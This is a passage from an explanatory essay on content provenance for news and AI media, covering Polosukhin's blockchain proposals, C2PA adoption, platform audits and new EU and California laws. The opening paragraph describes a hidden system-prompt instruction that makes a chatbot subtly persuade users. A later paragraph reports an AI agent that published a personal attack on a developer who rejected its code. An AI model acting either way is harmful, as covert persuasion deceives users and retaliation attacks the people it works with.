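A reader who gets her news from a chatbot may never see the Courier's signature, only a summary that whoever controls the model can slant. This is the clearest link between the 2023 scheme and user-owned AI. Polosukhin gave Cognitive Revolution an example of the personal "control and manipulation" he had warned of in January 2024: if a user starts a conversation by telling ChatGPT to subtly persuade her of something, it will start doing so while they discuss another topic. The company could put the same instruction in the system prompt, which users don't see.

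Polosukhin's remedy is to check the model itself. TWIML's *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin* (September 2025) lists open training to expose hidden biases, proof of which model ran, and mathematically verified limits on what AI agents can do.

Polosukhin relies on confidential computing to prove which model ran. The operator loads the model into protected hardware that hides the user's data, even from the operator. The hardware signs a report of what it is running, and the user's software can compare this report with the published version. NEAR AI, which he founded, offers open-weight models on such hardware.

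Polosukhin said in 2025 that confidential computing added 1 to 5 per cent to the computing work, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of the same answer would make it at least 1,000 times slower. A ten-second answer would therefore take at most 10.5 seconds with confidential computing, but nearly three hours or more with the proof. The faster method requires users to trust Nvidia, which certifies the chips. Polosukhin called this a pragmatic compromise, but it is in tension with his objection to certificate authorities, since Nvidia plays much the same role.

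Proof of which model produced an answer is different from proof of who published it. If the Courier prints an article written by a chatbot, the newspaper's signature shows that the Courier vouches for the text. A report from the hardware could show that a particular model generated it. If an editor changes one sentence, the article no longer matches the model's output, but the Courier can still sign the final version. Proof of the model also can't expose a deepfake whose maker supplies no hardware report.

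Training is harder to verify. In October 2025 Polosukhin told Cognitive Revolution that models should be "farm to table", with every ingredient known, because what goes into a model determines how it behaves. A month earlier he had described training on private data that nobody could inspect, with open-source software to filter it. Outsiders could check the filter but couldn't search the data for anything the filter had missed. Even with a complete list of the training data, nobody could read all the text that goes into a large model, let alone use it to predict how the model would behave.

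By March 2026 Polosukhin was describing blockchain to Bankless as a "root of trust" for AI agents, with a global registry of identities and a way to agree on software upgrades. Reputation may work better for agents than it does for newspapers, because the chain can record whether an agent paid what it owed. But an owner can discard an agent with a bad record and launch another. DiResta describes an agent that published a personal attack on a software developer who had rejected its code, while its owner stayed hidden. She wants credentials that connect agents to a responsible person, which a registry of agents alone would not do.

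### Open models and missing labels

Polosukhin favours open models, which anyone can download and modify. He told Cognitive Revolution that companies use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep profitable models closed. He argued that anyone determined to misuse AI will find another model or steal one. Nathan Labenz, the host, replied that a company can at least switch off a model it runs itself during an attack. Polosukhin accepted that a community could vote to filter a shared model's answers, but thought this would only slow people down, because they can retrain an open model themselves.

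If he is right, a determined forger can always avoid watermarks and similar labels by taking an open model and removing the code that adds them. Gregory likewise said that media transparency is much harder to achieve with open-source models. Labels could still catch careless forgers who use the most convenient commercial tool, but the case for signing genuine content grows stronger as capable models circulate more freely. Polosukhin does not appear to have made this argument, which supports signatures of any kind, including C2PA's, and gives publishers no particular reason to use a blockchain.

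## Whether provenance is adopted, and whether it changes what people believe

Start-ups were putting news on blockchains before Polosukhin proposed it. Po.et, launched in 2017, came closest to sign-and-trace. It timestamped articles on Bitcoin's blockchain along with details such as the title and author, so a writer could show when a text existed and who had claimed it. Trive, from the same period, planned to pay a crowd of researchers to check news stories and record what they found. Both projects are defunct. Fact Protocol, a later project, also records fact-checkers' verdicts, but no major news organisation appears to depend on it.

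Po.et's problem was probably lack of demand. Few readers doubt that the Courier's articles come from the Courier, and anyone who does can check its website.

War photography is a better use. In 2023 Reuters, Canon and Starling Lab ran a pilot with a photojournalist in Ukraine. A prototype camera signed each picture as she took it, Reuters registered the picture on a public blockchain, and the record also included the picture desk's edits. The pilot covered the whole route from camera to customer, but Reuters does not appear to have made blockchain registration routine. In April 2024 a Starling Lab essay recommended hashes, timestamps and signatures, but deliberately did not recommend blockchains themselves. It mentions a timestamping service that published its hashes in the *New York Times*, which works because nobody can collect and replace every printed copy.

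Neither NEAR nor any publisher appears to have deployed sign-and-trace. The system that companies did adopt, at least on paper, is C2PA.

### Who attaches credentials

The coalition behind C2PA lists hundreds of members, including Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Membership is a poor guide to whether a company labels what its own AI tools produce. In October 2025 OpenAI said it attached Content Credentials to every video from Sora, but the version it offered to software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark. Meta is on the coalition's steering committee, yet it did not seem to be attaching credentials to pictures from meta.ai when the publication Indicator checked in early 2026.

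Apple's iPhone 18 Pro has a camera mode called Reference Image that signs the pixel data at the sensor. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign it in Apple's name, outside C2PA. MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026) reports that Apple likens the result to a film negative and promises "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor" at a specific time. Developers quickly raised the photographed-screen problem and pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

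Apple could raise the share of signed photographs much faster than newsrooms can, if people use the mode and other companies' software checks the signature. But one company would then be vouching for everybody's pictures, which is roughly what Polosukhin wanted to avoid.

Some public bodies have started signing too. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its own material, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. The same month, 小寺 (2026) reported from a provenance conference in Tokyo that people had expected C2PA to expose fakes but now look to it to prove that real footage is real. The article, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, gives Ukraine's public broadcaster as a leading example. Polosukhin took the same position in 2023, although he chose a different technology.

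Readers still need to be sceptical of content that a government has signed. The White House posted a digitally altered photograph of a woman arrested at a protest and did not clarify whether the alteration was intentional, according to Particle News' *DHS confirms AI video use*.

### What platforms do with them

In its October 2025 test, The Washington Post made a video with Sora and confirmed that the file carried credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer. It then posted the clip to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any warning. It labelled the clip "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, in a description that viewers had to open.

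Indicator ran a larger audit at about the same time, publishing 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

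Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent each, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* dates the audit to March 2026 and reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI's models.

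The system can work when the maker attaches the data and the platform reads it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's main promoters, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal use. When platforms do show a label, it can be hard to see. A writer at The Verge had never come across TikTok's or YouTube's labels while browsing, even on obviously AI-generated videos.

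TikTok took a seat on the coalition's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Meta already had a seat when Instagram came last in the audit, so membership is weak evidence that a platform will perform well.

These tests measured labels on AI content, whereas Polosukhin wanted signatures on genuine content. But a platform that discards OpenAI's credentials on upload will probably discard the Courier's too. An on-chain record would survive the upload, but if the platform recompressed the picture, it would no longer match the record.

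### The law catches up

Polosukhin dismissed regulation as impractical in 2023. Europe and California have both legislated since, and the first deadlines have passed.

The EU AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and people who use it to make deepfakes must label them. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), and that grace period has now expired. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

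Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that content in circulation before August doesn't need a mark. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. The Act requires the makers of AI content to mark it, but doesn't require a newspaper to sign a genuine photograph. It will catch companies and careless users, but a forger running an open model at home can ignore it.

California's law is closer to what Polosukhin had in mind because it also covers cameras and the platforms that distribute their pictures. The text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) has three dates:

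| Date | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show it, and not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Embed the device's name and the time of capture by default |

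A second law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law removed the exemption for AI systems with a million monthly users or fewer and dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. The hidden disclosure is still required. The legislature's summary, in CalMatters (2026), mentions no change to the dates for platforms and cameras.

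The 2027 rule directly addresses what the Washington Post found, but it has gaps. Platforms must keep the data only "to the extent technically feasible", and the penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. If a court treated a year of stripping credentials as one continuing violation, the total would be about $1.8 million, which a large platform could easily afford, though it could be enormous if the court counted every stripped file.

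The law also favours C2PA over a blockchain. It protects signatures and provenance data that follow a widely adopted specification from a recognised body, and it requires platforms to look for data in the file or attached to it. A platform would have no duty to search NEAR for an entry about the Courier's photograph. Regulation could therefore spread signing without spreading the use of Polosukhin's own system.

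California also tries to close the open-model gap. From January 2027, sites that offer models for download may not knowingly supply one that omits the required disclosures, though people could still modify a model afterwards to remove them.

### Honest people without signatures

Smith reported that Alex Bores would rather make signing the default than teach people to spot visual glitches. Bores compares signing with HTTPS, but the comparison leaves out the platforms. A browser connects directly to the bank and warns the customer if the connection is not secure, whereas a photograph usually reaches its viewer through a platform that may have removed the signature.

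Platforms can undo most of the benefit of signing by stripping signatures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are fake and, as before, none of the fakes is validly signed. If publishers sign 95 per cent of the 900 genuine clips, 45 remain unsigned, which gives the 69 per cent chance that an unsigned clip is fake. If platforms then strip half of those signatures, about 472 genuine clips reach viewers unsigned, and the chance drops to 17 per cent. That is not far above the 10.5 per cent when publishers sign only one genuine clip in twenty.

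If the platforms behave as they should and the 69 per cent figure is right, the 45 honest clips are at risk. Some may come from old phones or from archives that predate signing, and others from people who have good reason not to sign. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from Sam Gregory's organisation, WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require editing software that uses C2PA, and she gave that software her name, email address and country when she installed it.

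The 69 per cent figure is wrong for someone like her. Suppose all 45 genuine unsigned clips come from a group of people who never sign anything, and one in ten of that group's clips is fake, just as elsewhere. The group then has 50 clips, five of them fake, and the other 95 unsigned clips are fakes from outside it. A viewer who knows that a clip comes from this group should put the chance that it is fake at 10 per cent, because the group's genuine clips are unsigned too. A viewer who doesn't know will put it at 69 per cent, which is right for unsigned clips in general but badly unfair to her.

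Her best option is to find an editor who will check the footage and publish it under the newspaper's signature. That protects her name, but it leaves a person without institutional backing dependent on an institution to be believed. Polosukhin hoped to free people from that dependence.

Bores doesn't expect labels to prevent every harm. He points out that a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl can harm her even when everyone knows it is fake, so he also wants laws against such uses.

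### What readers make of it

Experiments suggest that viewers often don't draw sensible conclusions from a signature, contrary to the assumption so far. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media images and videos to 595 people in the United States and Britain, with and without provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive media, as its promoters intend, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images.

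The same experiment also included incomplete or invalid provenance information, which in some cases led people to disbelieve honest media. Participants tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture, so they took a flawed record as evidence of a lie. Parsons of Adobe was one of the researchers, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as hostile.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory when Meta put a "Made by AI" tag on pictures that photographers had only edited in Photoshop, because Photoshop attaches Content Credentials automatically. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" after complaints, according to The Verge. The photographers would have avoided the tag by removing their credentials, which gives honest people a reason to remove credentials that the system needs them to keep.

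Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that labelling content as AI-generated informs people that it is fake, The Washington Post reported. But a video may still influence people's judgement even when they know it is fake. In a *Communications Psychology* study summarised by Particle News, people still relied on a deepfaked confession after the researchers had told them it was fabricated. If a plain warning has this little effect, a small icon that opens a list of editing software will probably have less.

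Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) conclude in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* that provenance technology improves transparency and accountability, but that people must still decide for themselves what to believe. I think that is right, although it applies just as much to detection.

### Calling a real recording fake

A politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of such false claims the "liar's dividend", and Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some also saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. These denials raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. They worked against written reports but had little or no effect against video.

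The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date, because the researchers did this work before anyone with a phone could generate a convincing clip. People who now see such clips every day may find the excuse more plausible. For written reports, Polosukhin's idea of having the interviewee co-sign could help a great deal, because a politician who had signed his own quotes could not disown them later. However, he would be unlikely to co-sign a report of a scandal about himself.

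A signature from a camera would be strong evidence against a false denial. But the most damaging recordings often come from a waiter or a junior aide with a hidden phone, who has every reason to stay anonymous. Once nearly all honest media carried signatures, the politician would have a better excuse than he has today. He could truthfully say that the recording is unsigned and, on the figures above, that most unsigned recordings are fake.

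### Editors, courts and banks

The best reply to the disappointing experiments is that provenance can be useful even if ordinary readers don't use it. An insurer deciding on a $20,000 claim has good reason to spend ten minutes on a picture that someone scrolling through a feed would look at for a second or two.

Such organisations can also avoid the problem of partial adoption by setting their own rules. A picture desk that buys from 30 photographers can require them all to use signing cameras and send their files directly. No platform can strip the data on the way, and every genuine file should carry a signature, so a missing one is a warning. The desk can then telephone the photographer, which settles most doubtful cases.

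The Starling Lab essay describes how Reuters showed that a picture supposedly of Dutch farmers protesting in 2022 was from 2019, simply by finding the earlier version. If Reuters signed such verdicts, anyone could pass them on intact, and an editor could check a second-hand claim that Reuters had called a picture fake. This use of signatures protects the fact-checker's work, which may be more valuable than protecting the picture. It also suits the approach of David Karger, an MIT professor who, according to Particle News, wants a broader set of trusted verifiers and tools that let users choose which ones to prioritise. Polosukhin's communities of auditors would fit this approach well.

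The main question a signature and a timestamp leave open is whether the scene was real, and a court can help answer it by questioning the person who held the camera. If the two sides distrust each other's record-keeping, a public blockchain or an independent timestamping service is a reasonable way to record the timestamp.

Banks have a harder problem, because a fraudster may have made the signed photograph of a customer's face by pointing a phone at a screen, and the bank usually has no one who knows the customer. InfoQ reported that developers questioned whether identity checks were the right use for Apple's Reference Image. A signed picture of a dented car has the same weakness, but the insurer can send someone to inspect the car.
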